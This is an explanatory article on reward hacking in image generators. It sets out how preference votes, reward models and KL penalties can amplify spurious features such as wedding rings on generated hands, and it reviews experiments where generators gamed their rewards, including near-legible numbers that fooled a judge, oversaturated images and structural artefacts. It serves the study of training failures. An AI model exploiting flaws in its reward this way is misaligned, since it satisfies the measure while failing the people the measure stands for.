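# Reward hacking through spurious preference correlations in image generators

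## How image generators learn from human preferences

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train a neural network on a large collection of captioned images, then adjust it so that people like its pictures better. This adjustment, called post-training, includes fine-tuning on selected images, learning from pairs of images that someone has compared, and reinforcement learning, in which the network learns to raise a numerical score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which images people tend to choose. The reward model only approximates what people want. If a detail that nobody asked for happens to appear often in the images people chose, training on the score can make that detail common. This effect, a form of reward hacking, is one suggested cause of the wedding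 rings that appear on generated hands.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, and many use a variant known as flow matching. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. The program begins with an image of pure random noise. A network takes in the noisy image, a number t that runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (a clean image) and a numerical encoding of the prompt. It outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of change for every pixel. The program moves the image one small step, lowers t and calls the network again. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps in their experiments. Coarse layout settles first and fine detail later. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so for each prompt c the generator defines a probability distribution over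 images x, written p(x | c), and one can measure how often a given feature appears.

The network learns these velocities from finished pictures. The training software takes a captioned image x₀, draws random noise ε and blends the two into x_t = tε + (1 − t)x₀. The network has to predict ε − x₀, the straight line from the picture to the noise, from the blend and the caption alone. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation. Generation follows the line in reverse. Many different pictures could have produced the same blend, so the prediction with the lowest error is an average over them, weighted by how common they are. The model therefore learns the frequencies in the training set. If most brides in the captioned pictures wear a ring, a ring on a generated bride correctly reflects the training data.

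McAllister and colleagues point out that this kind of training has a single best solution, which the dataset fixes, so it keeps correcting every aspect of the image at once. Post-training loses that property. Its aims are vague (more beautiful pictures, better composition, more expressive light) and nobody can write them as a formula, so developers substitute proxy rewards that a computer can calculate. Aspects of the image that the proxy does not measure can then drift. For example, a reward for legible lettering can damage the rest of the picture.

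### The training stages of Krea 2

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, gives a recent and fairly complete account of the whole sequence, stage by stage. Krea 2 is a text-to-image diffusion model that Krea (2026), a maker of image tools, released on 22 June.

Pretraining starts with billions of images at 256 pixels and moves up to 512 and then 1,024. The training signal is the prediction error just described, which comes from the pictures and their captions. To caption an image, text-recognition software reads any lettering, a captioning model produces a long description, and a cheaper language model rewrites it in various lengths and formats. Before training, the team removes duplicates, concepts that occur too often, and AI-generated pictures, which biased the output even in small proportions.

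Midtraining still uses captioned images, but people choose collections that cover particular styles and subjects well. Software sorts the images into clusters, and a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, names the clusters and flags suspect ones for human review. The team also searched its captions for about 5 million concepts from Wikipedia and prioritized images whose captions mentioned rare ones.

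For supervised fine-tuning, the team selected a small set of highly aesthetic pictures by hand. The network still learns by imitation and receives no score, but human taste influences it through the choice of pictures.

Preference optimisation is the first training stage to use comparisons. Each preference pair consists of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one won. An automated pipeline first produces pairs in bulk, most of which include at least one image from the model in training. A calibration round then uses only human annotations, made by in-house staff who know the model's strengths and quirks. The best-known method for learning from such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. It widens the gap between the model's likelihood of producing the winner and its likelihood of producing the loser, relative to a reference copy of the model. Lee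 and colleagues noticed that, as this gap widened in their model, both likelihoods fell, with the loser's falling faster. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained artefacts appeared late in training. They changed the DPO formula to limit the drift.

Reinforcement learning is the last of the main stages. The generator makes a group of images for a prompt, reward models score each one, and the update makes the images that beat the group's average more likely. Krea 2 has four rewards:

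- A general aesthetic model, which learned from pairwise preference annotations and does most of the driving.
- A prompt-following reward. The system breaks each prompt into requirements that it can check, and a judge model tests the image against them.
- A text-rendering reward, for lettering.
- An artefact and structure reward, for faults of form such as extra fingers or malformed limbs. The team added it because training on aesthetics and prompt-following alone let such faults through.

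The team also removes prompts that are too easy or too hard. All the images in a group generated from such a prompt get nearly the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Krea 2 pairs its image model with a prompt expander, a separately trained language model that rewrites a short request as the kind of long caption the image model saw in pretraining. Krea's engineers first fine-tuned the expander on pairs of long captions and synthetic short ones. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding image quality and faithfulness to the request, and withholding reward when the expander added clearly unprompted content. Lee and colleagues report that such expanders can settle into "a single safe, high-reward house style", and that they had to reward visual variety throughout to prevent this. If an image contains an object the user never mentioned, the expander, rather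 than the image model, may have added it.

### From votes to a score

Krea's aesthetic reward rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a scale. It assigns each image a single number r, its score for the prompt c, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two images with equal scores each win half the time. An image that leads by one point wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

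To train the reward model, developers show it the winner and loser of each recorded vote and adjust its weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which makes the recorded votes as probable as possible under the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used this loss to train what they describe as the first general-purpose reward model of human preference for text-to-image generation. Their annotators, recruited with the help of a data annotation company, rated four to nine images per prompt for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, and then ranked them. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, and the 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs in total. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a Bradley–Terry model on about 5 million votes from Arena,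 a public site where users compare the output of competing models.

These votes are noisy. Annotators in the ImageReward project agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of image pairs, where chance would give 50, and the reward model matched human choices at about the same rate. This kind of noise averages out over enough votes, but systematic coincidences remain. The loss cannot distinguish them from real preferences because a vote records which image won but not why.

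Suppose that images with a ring win 60 per cent of their comparisons against images without one, but only because they have better light. A reward model that detects the ring but not the light will fit the votes best by adding about 0.4 to the score of every image with a ring, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6. If it also detects the light, and the light accounts for all the wins, the ring's bonus shrinks towards zero. The size of the ring's bonus therefore depends largely on which features the reward model can easily detect.

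### The KL penalty and what it permits

A generator that did nothing but maximise the reward would end up producing whichever few images score highest. Developers therefore commonly add a charge for moving away from the starting point. In its usual form the objective, for each prompt c, is to maximise

E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_ref).

Here E[r(c, x)] is the average reward of the images x that the new model produces. The reference distribution p_ref is that of the model before this stage, and p_new is that of the model being trained. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) over the new model's images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the new model puts more weight on images that the old one rarely made. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

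The objective has an exact ideal solution:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c).

The new probability of an image, p*, is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by a constant Z(c) that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof that p* maximises the objective, though it uses β for the inverse. With the β used here, the objective for any distribution q equals β log Z(c) − β · KL(q ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q = p*, so p* is the best choice.

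If a ring adds a fixed bonus δ to the reward, regardless of what else is in the picture, the odds of a ring (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) grow by a factor of exp(δ/β). With the bonus of 0.4 from the invented example and a base rate of 2 per cent (how often the feature appeared before this stage), the ring ends up in about 5 per cent of images when β = 0.4, 53 per cent when β = 0.1 and 98 per cent when β = 0.05. A slight preference in the votes can therefore put a feature in nearly every image if the penalty is weak enough. Because the solution only multiplies the existing odds, a feature with a base rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

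The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so a larger β holds back both the ring and the better light. Lu describes the same trade-off, in which pushing hard for reward risks reward hacking and pushing gently gives weaker alignment with what the reward measures.

Real training only approximates the ideal. The exact probability of an image under a diffusion model is impractical to compute, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the ratio of new to old probabilities from the two models' prediction errors, while *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) writes the penalty separately for each denoising step. Some of the faster methods also periodically update the reference model towards the current one. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the reference follows too closely, the drift builds up and feeds reward hacking. This happens because, if every round reached its ideal solution, n rounds would multiply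 the original probabilities by exp(n · r/β), the same as a single round with a penalty n times weaker. The remedy from Zhu and colleagues includes a further penalty that ties the model to its fixed, pretrained version.

### Reward hacking, spurious correlation and over-representation

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking, in the informal sense, as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The flaw may lie in the reward itself or in the environment, such as a bug in a game. An image generator has no game world to exploit, so nearly all of its reward hacking comes from flaws in the reward.

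Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Call any fixed way of behaving a policy π; a generator with a given set of weights is one. Let J₁(π) be its average reward under one reward function and J₂(π) its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

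J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if a change in behavior can count as an improvement under one and a loss under the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally, but which earns reward only for the attic. The robot earns one point for cleaning only the attic and none for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner values the first at one point and the second at two. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

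Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that practically every proxy in use fails such a standard. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, and that hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the original policy. In one of their experiments, on a language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Training without a penalty cut that reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

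Whether a flaw as mild as an added ring counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. A generator that makes better pictures than its predecessor, but also puts rings on hands, has not hacked its reward by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, because it improved on balance. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy is still hackable, because the same generator without the rings would score lower on the proxy and higher with users. A looser working definition suits image models better, in which reward hacking means that the measured reward rises while the quality it was supposed to track stays level or falls. When Ban and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept climbing while the actual quality levelled off and then declined.

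A spurious correlation, unlike reward hacking, is present in the data before anyone trains a generator. It links a feature to good scores for some reason other than raters valuing that feature. It may do no harm if the reward model never learns it or if a strong penalty keeps the generator from changing much. Reward hacking can also happen without a spurious correlation. Krea's extra fingers, for example, could arise simply because the rewards failed to count them as a fault, even if they were no more common among the winning images. If raters do like rings, the correlation between rings and good scores is genuine, but optimisation may still push the feature much further than any of them would want.

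Over-representation in the training data can give a model a visual habit without any score being involved. During pretraining, Krea 2 tended to produce flat-colour backgrounds and borders. Lee and colleagues filtered out the training images that caused this, using measures such as colour entropy and the share of black or white pixels. In the formula for the ideal solution, p_ref captures over-representation and exp(r/β) captures the effect of preferences, but the finished model contains only their product. Separating the two requires measuring the base rate in the checkpoint from before post-training, which can't be done from the finished pictures alone.

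## The wedding ring on generated hands

In *Generative Media Beyond the Demo*, a panel discussion at a conference for AI engineers, Erhan, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind mentioned that their own model tends to put wedding rings on hands. They guessed at the reason but described no investigation, and nobody has publicly established the cause.

### What the developers reported

The remark came up while the panel was praising colleagues inside Google who try out new checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and complain about what they find. One complaint was that an optimisation that had looked fine to the developers had blurred the detail in somebody's grass. One of these testers had apparently also posted some generated hands in a chat channel, and a panellist remembered wondering "why is there wedding ring in every hand?" The panellist had never noticed the rings before. The panel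 agreed that the developers would not necessarily have spotted them on their own.

Shane Gu, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, responded that it sounded like very common reward hacking. Gu added that developers rely heavily on preference data, and that a spurious correlation in that data can lead to reward hacking "in many weird ways". The exchange lasted about half a minute before the host changed the subject.

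Gu knows how such models learn, so the guess deserves more weight than an outsider's, but it is still a first reaction. The panel did not name the model. It could be Nano Banana, which makes and edits images, or Gemini Omni, which makes and edits video, since the panel's members work on these models and had been discussing the colours in Omni's output a minute earlier. They gave no count or prompts, and did not say whether the rings also appeared on children or on both hands at once. In conversation, "every hand" can mean nearly all of them or just a surprising number.

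### Where the rings might come from

The report gives so little detail that several explanations fit it. They can all be true, since a reward can amplify a pattern the model learned from the photographs.

The simplest explanation is that the rings come from the training photographs and that reward plays no part. In most photographs hands are small and partly hidden. Know Your Mobile's *Why Does The AI Tools Struggle With Drawing Hands?* reproduces remarks to BuzzFeed News in which a spokesperson for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used this point to explain why generators drew hands badly. The spokesperson was not talking about rings. But if large, sharp pictures of hands are scarce, the few that exist could have an outsized influence, and people take them for particular reasons, such as selling jewellery, showing off a manicure or announcing an engagement.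 A generator that learned close-ups of hands from such pictures would draw many rings. This is plausible, but it depends on the share of ringed hands among clear photographs of hands in a large training set, which nobody has published.

Captions could make the effect worse. *Training Krea 2* (Lee, 2026) describes a close parallel in Krea's image model. Some training pictures were photographs of paintings hanging on a white wall. The captioning model described each painting but consistently left out the frame and the wall. When someone later asked for a painting, the generator showed it hanging on a white wall. Krea's engineers tried many ways to get the captioner to mention the wall, but none worked, so they removed such pictures or used fewer of them in training.

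The mechanism would be the same for rings. The network learns from captions which parts of a picture are optional. If every ring in the training set came with the word "ring", the network could learn to draw rings only when a prompt mentions them. If the caption reads "a woman's hand holding a cup", the network learns the ring as part of what a hand looks like. If, as an invented example, 30 per cent of clear photographs of hands show a ring and captions mention half of those rings, then 85 out of 100 photographs have a caption with no ring in it, and 15 of those 85, or 18 per cent, show a ring anyway. If captions never mention rings, the figure rises to 30 per cent. Leaving rings out of captions can therefore lead the network to draw rings that prompts don't mention, but it can't by itself make them more common than they are in the photographs. Guidance, a sampling technique used in many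 diffusion systems, can do so. It pushes each picture towards whatever distinguishes images with that caption from images in general, which can exaggerate a feature that was already typical.

Earlier in the panel, Gu made the related point that a network cannot easily distinguish features that cause something from features that only predict it. Gu suggested either using extremely varied training data or supplying the causal information in a description, which is roughly what a good caption does for a picture.

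Fine-tuning could raise the base rate of rings with far fewer images. If a developer's hand-picked set relied heavily on wedding photography or advertising, where professionals light and pose hands carefully, it would include rings too. Erhan told the panel that Omni's developers look for high-quality, professionally shot material. That fits the idea loosely, but Erhan did not say what the material shows, and much professional photography does not show weddings.

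Raters may also just like rings. A ring could make a hand look more finished, or more like a real person's, in which case the correlation would be genuine. Erhan described an experiment that shows how easily surface appeal sways raters. The team used Omni to generate new videos from descriptions of real ones, and people who compared the two mostly preferred the generated videos. Erhan pointed out that a generated clip can be sharper and have more pleasing skin tones without being more realistic or more useful. No published test has shown raters the same hand with and without a ring, so it isn't known whether jewellery has a similar appeal.

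Gu suggests a spurious correlation, in which raters like something else that happens to come with rings. The obvious candidate is a well-formed hand. Raters would choose the picture without the sixth finger, and that picture would have a ring more often than the other. If the ringed hands in the training photographs are mostly sharp close-ups in simple poses, the generator may have learned to draw those hands best. This explanation would then depend partly on the one about photographs, with preference training amplifying a link that pretraining had created. Nobody has published a measurement of the link between rings and well-formed hands in any generator's output.

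The ring could also come from a prompt expander, which Lee calls almost essential for a production system. If the expander turns "a hand holding a cup" into a paragraph that mentions a slim gold band, the image model draws the band because it is in the prompt. The panel did not mention whether the model with the rings has an expander. A developer can check this quickly by reading the expanded prompts. Finding a ring there would only partly explain the problem, since reinforcement learning on image scores can teach an expander spurious preferences too.

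Gu's judgement is the only public evidence that favours a preference-based cause over the other explanations. Outsiders could test the photograph explanation with finished models. Companies train on broadly similar pictures from the web, so if the ring comes from ordinary photographs, other companies' generators should draw it too. Another well-known tendency of image generators does appear across different companies' models.

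### Clocks at 10:10 and half-full wine glasses

Image generators tend to draw clocks showing ten past ten. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) measured this tendency in 52 models on the Magnific platform. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the images. In the other conditions, the clocks had to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and Cazzaniga varied how the prompt conveyed these times. Two AI systems read the dials in all 1,799 images without knowing which condition an image came from. A third AI system and Cazzaniga settled their disagreements.

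The 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34 per cent of images when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30 per cent when it described the position of the hands in words. Adding a drawing of a dial with the hands in the right place raised the figure to 75 per cent. The habit therefore often overrides an explicit request, rather than applying only when the user doesn't specify a time. There is no comparable evidence for the rings, and the DeepMind panel did not mention what happens when a prompt asks for bare fingers.

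Cazzaniga follows the usual explanation, that watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. The pattern appears across dozens of models, so it probably comes from something they share, and product photography is the obvious candidate. But Cazzaniga tested finished models, so the result can't rule out that raters who like the look of professional product shots strengthened the pattern during post-training.

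Preference training can also work against a photographic habit. Someone who asks an image generator for a completely full wine glass tends to get one that is half full, because people rarely photograph wine glasses filled to the brim. Pyatko (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, tried to correct this for Rapidata, a company that sells human annotations and so has an interest in the outcome. Fine-tuning on photographs of full glasses was impractical because there were too few of them. Pyatko instead had Stable Diffusion generate pairs of images, collected a preference for each pair and trained on the preferences with D3PO, a relative of DPO. One run used human judges and another used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a VLM judge (a vision-language model that scores or compares images). Each run used 12,800 pairs, and both kinds of judge received the same criteria and seven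 worked examples.

The glasses filled up in both runs, but in the GPT-4o run the bowl also began to extend past the edge of the picture, although one of the criteria required it to be completely visible. Pyatko traced this to GPT-4o's failure to recognise cropping. When asked directly whether a cropped bowl was fully inside the image, it incorrectly answered that it was. The generator was therefore not penalised for cropping, which became more common over 100 rounds of training. People who compared the two resulting models preferred the one that had learned from human judges, by a margin that reached roughly 60 to 70 per cent in the later rounds.

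In another run, with a different reinforcement-learning method, the glasses were completely full but the liquid looked more like beer. Pyatko suggests that a brimming glass of beer is easier for generators to draw than a brimming glass of wine. The beer was an unintended side effect, which appeared because beer was correlated with fullness in the pictures the model could already make. According to the preference explanation, rings were correlated with well-formed hands in the same way.

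### How indifferent raters can put a ring on nearly every hand

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how people who don't care about rings could cause a generator to draw them everywhere.

Suppose a generator has drawn 200 hands. Of the 100 well-formed hands, 30 have a ring, and of the 100 malformed hands, 10 have one. The base rate of rings is therefore 40 in 200, or 20 per cent. Raters compare two hands at a time and look only at their form. They choose the better-formed hand, or choose at random if the two are equally good or equally bad.

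Now compare a random ringed hand with a random bare one. Of the 40 ringed hands, 30 are well formed, or 75 per cent. Of the 160 bare hands, 70 are well formed, or 43.75 per cent. There are three possible outcomes:

- Only the ringed hand is well formed. This happens in 0.75 × 0.5625 = 42.2 per cent of comparisons, and the ringed hand wins.
- Only the bare hand is well formed. This happens in 0.25 × 0.4375 = 10.9 per cent, and the bare hand wins.
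- The two hands match in form. This happens in the remaining 46.9 per cent, and each hand wins half the time.

The ringed hand wins 42.2 + 23.4 = 65.6 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can detect only rings fits these votes best by adding log(0.656 / 0.344), or about 0.65, to the score of any hand with a ring, even though the votes reflect no preference for rings.

A real reward model can detect more than rings. If it judged form perfectly and could give form unlimited weight, the ring bonus would drop to zero, but judging form is hard. If the model judges form correctly nine times in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to rings, the best fit still includes a ring bonus of about 0.35, because a ring is useful evidence about form wherever the direct judgment might be wrong. A slightly more accurate model might keep a bonus of 0.3.

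The KL-penalised solution multiplies the odds of a ring by exp(0.3/β). A base rate of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. At β = 1 the odds rise to 0.34, which puts a ring on 25 per cent of hands, a change hardly anyone would notice. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 20 and the rate is 83 per cent, and at β = 0.05 they are about 400 and 99 per cent. The table also gives results for the cruder reward model and for a generator that starts with more rings.

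| Base rate and ring bonus | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% base rate, bonus 0.3 | 25% | 83% | 99% |
| 20% base rate, bonus 0.65 | 32% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% base rate, bonus 0.3 | 37% | 90% | 99% |

The result assumes that the preference pairs are random draws from the generator's own output, that the ring bonus is the same in every picture, that training reaches the ideal solution, and that raters never misjudge form. Rater mistakes would weaken the effect without removing it. If raters picked the better-formed hand only 80 per cent of the time, the cruder reward model's bonus would fall from 0.65 to about 0.38.

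The calculation also assumes that whatever else the reward favours is independent of rings in the generator's output. This assumption fails in the example if the reward favours good form, as any sensible reward for hands would. If it did so strongly enough that every hand came out well formed, rings would rise from 20 to 30 per cent with no ring bonus, because 30 per cent of the well-formed hands had one to begin with. The bottom row of the table shows what the bonus adds from there. A moderate increase in rings after post-training could therefore be a side effect of better hands, but a ring on nearly every hand would need an additional cause.

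Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, present theorems and experiments suggesting that both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback make a model put weight on every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even if every recorded preference is correct and the data are unlimited. In one of their tests, which reversed the spurious correlations, a neural network's accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 preference pairs. The test did not involve images, so it supports the general mechanism rather than anything specific to rings, but it suggests that collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix the problem.

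Only comparisons between equally well-formed hands, one with a ring and one without, show directly that the ring is irrelevant, because the ringed hand wins exactly half of them. Thornley and colleagues propose deliberately collecting such ties and including them in training.

### Whether a harmless ring counts as reward hacking

Suppose preference training did cause the rings, and every picture is good, with a five-fingered hand, attractive light and a correctly placed ring. Gu called this reward hacking without hesitation. Elsewhere in the field, some uses of the term would include this case and others would exclude it.

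Much of the work on image generators uses "reward hacking" for pictures that score well and look bad. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training on a range of reward models commonly yields images full of visible artefacts. It proposes adding a reward model trained on a small set of images with and without such artefacts. This remedy would presumably leave a neat ring on a neat hand alone, because the ring is not a structural artefact. Nor would it count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, provided the pictures improved overall. A narrow definition also keeps the term useful, since one that included every change raters did not specifically ask for would apply to nearly every trained generator.

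Deng and Yang (2024) use the phrase "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where the data and the training process reinforce a spurious feature. In their example, if people tend to prefer longer answers, a language model may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. A long answer can be good, as can an image of a hand with a ring, but the training is at fault for rewarding the length or the ring itself.

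The invented example lets us calculate the reward and the raters' opinion separately. At β = 0.1, rings go from 20 to 83 per cent of hands, and the ring bonus adds 0.19 to the average reward. The effect on the quality of the hands depends on how the generator produces more rings. The ideal solution only changes how often existing kinds of picture appear. Ringed hands become more common, and since 75 per cent of them are well formed, the share of well-formed hands rises from 50 to 70 per cent, even if the reward consists only of the ring bonus. Raters who care only about form would choose the new model's hands over the old one's about 60 per cent of the time. This is a clumsy way to improve hands, but it does improve them, so it is hard to call it hacking.

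A real generator may not behave like this. Training adjusts weights that all its pictures share, so the generator may learn to draw rings on good and bad hands alike. The average reward would then rise by the same 0.19, but the share of well-formed hands would stay at 50 per cent and raters would see no improvement, which fits the working definition of reward hacking. The two outcomes would look similar to someone who noticed only the rings, so the DeepMind report isn't enough to determine which one occurred.

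The rings also make the output less varied, and users probably value variety. One hand with a wedding ring is fine, but a hundred requests for a hand that all return wedding rings are a worse result than a mixture, particularly for a user who wanted a teenager or a surgeon at work. A reward model scores one image at a time, and the training objective averages those scores, so neither measures how common the rings have become. Raters who compare two pictures can't see this either. Counting the lost variety as a loss of quality makes the case for reward hacking much stronger.

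Engineers can act before settling the terminology. The combined reward that Ban and colleagues designed has one component that penalises unwanted additions to a picture and another that penalises reward-hacking behaviour they had already observed. The first could penalise a ring that nobody requested, whatever its cause. The term "reward hacking" matters more for diagnosis, because it implies that a reward produced the detail. If the rings came from wedding photographs in the pretraining data, they are not reward hacking, and changing the reward model would suppress them without addressing the cause.

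Tracing a harmless detail can also reveal something about training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a language model's verbal habit, which people found either delightful or annoying, as an example of how reward signals can shape behaviour in unexpected ways. A ring is easy to see and count, but the same process could lead a generator to favour a skin tone or a body type, which raters might be slower to recognise as an addition.

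## Training on one reward at a time

Researchers have tested the effects of individual rewards by training copies of an open image generator, each on a different reward, and comparing their pictures. The copies start out identical, so if only one develops a recurring visual feature, its reward is the likely cause.

### Two early reports

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion on several rewards separately. One reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. The vision-language model LLaVA wrote a short description of the picture, and software scored how close its meaning was to the prompt's. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA's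 descriptions relied on the lettering, so near-legible text earned the reward without the right number of turtles.

The lettering is an unrequested detail with a known cause, but it differs from the ring in Gu's explanation. It raised the score directly because of an error in the judge, whether or not it appeared alongside anything people liked.

Another result from the same reward is a closer parallel. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like during training, although the reward did not measure style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but did not test which was right. Pictures of animals doing human activities are probably more often cartoons than photographs in the pretraining data, so it may have been easier for the generator to satisfy the prompt with a cartoon. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the contents of a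 simple cartoon more easily. The first explanation depends on what the generator could already draw, while the second depends on a flaw in the reward.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a faster method, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It calculates how a small change to each trained weight would alter the reward and adjusts the weights accordingly. They trained versions of Stable Diffusion on the same 45 animal prompts with three rewards, then generated pictures from the same starting noise. One reward came from a network that predicts aesthetic ratings. The other two, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPS), were learned from people's choices between pairs of images. The three rewards led to quite different pictures, and those from HPS were generally more colourful and less photorealistic.

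These effects also appeared on prompts outside the training set. The HPS version was trained only on animals, but it drew other subjects in the same style. A larger run that combined all three rewards sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt called for a simple drawing. Training on the aesthetic reward for long enough made the pictures nearly identical. Clark and colleagues tried adding a term that rewarded differences between images, but this lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

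Clark and colleagues also showed that a reward can fill pictures with an object that the prompt does not mention. The prompt was "a bowl of fruit", and the reward was an object detector's score for strawberries. The bowls contained more and more strawberries as training went on. They chose this reward deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary preference votes would produce a bonus for rings. It does confirm the last step of the preference explanation, that a bonus for an object makes that object common.

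### Four versions of Janus-Pro

Yunqi Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Janus-Pro-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Janus-Pro builds a picture out of discrete pieces, one after another, instead of removing noise. The formula for the ideal solution still applies, because it concerns only the probabilities of finished images. They trained four versions by reinforcement learning:

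- One on HPS, to represent rewards based on human preference.
- One on Grounding DINO (GDino), an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present and in the right place.
- One on ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- One on HPS and GDino together.

Each run made three passes through the same set of prompts, or about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues tracked eight automatic scores, including the three they used as rewards. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

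Each version improved mainly on its own reward and on scores that measure similar things. The GDino and ORM versions' HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores clearly fell. The HPS version also improved on the aesthetic score, but its GDino and ORM scores fell. Three other scores (PickScore, a question-answering test of prompt matching, and a general-purpose reward model) did not rise consistently in any run.

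The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid colours, busy backgrounds and, according to Hong and colleagues' poster, dramatic lighting. When these changes went further, the images became over-saturated and objects became less accurate in shape and position. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the main object in the middle and little of interest behind it. GDino is an object detector, so it doesn't reward a convincing background, and ORM's training had relied on prompts about objects.

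All four versions also produced structural artefacts. They drew warped rackets when prompted for a cup above a tennis racket, and when prompted for a person to the right of a bear, they sometimes merged the two, putting a bear's head on a human body. Other pictures had duplicated limbs or overlapping outlines.

Combining HPS with GDino made training steadier and gave moderate gains on both kinds of score. The pictures still looked over-saturated, which Hong and colleagues attribute to training that remained biased towards gains in HPS. Simple arithmetic shows why a second reward may not help with a problem like this. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum, w₁ · HPS + w₂ · GDino, and that vivid colour adds δ₁ to the HPS score and δ₂ to the GDino score. The ideal solution then multiplies the odds of vivid colour by

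exp((w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂) / β).

If the detector ignores colour, δ₂ is zero and the bonus from HPS remains. Lowering w₁ would weaken that bonus, but also everything useful that HPS contributes. The second reward cancels the bias only if it penalises vivid colour. If neither reward penalises a malformed racket, no choice of weights will make their sum penalise it.

### Clean and faulty pictures compared

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated images to test whether existing rewards penalise such faults. Both images in each pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one free of artefacts and the other faulty. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so random scoring would earn about 50 per cent.

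| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score within about 7 points of 50 per cent in 95 tests out of 100, so the result for HPS is indistinguishable from chance. The Aesthetic Score falls just below that range, so it may slightly favour the faulty images. ImageReward, the preference model from Xu and colleagues, does clearly better than chance but still ranks the faulty image higher in nearly a third of pairs.

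GDino and ORM have a different weakness. Each gave both images the same score in more than 70 per cent of pairs, and a generator that learns by comparing scores gets no information from a tie. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four. Their accuracy of just under 60 per cent therefore reflects a failure to detect most faults rather than a mixture of good and bad judgements.

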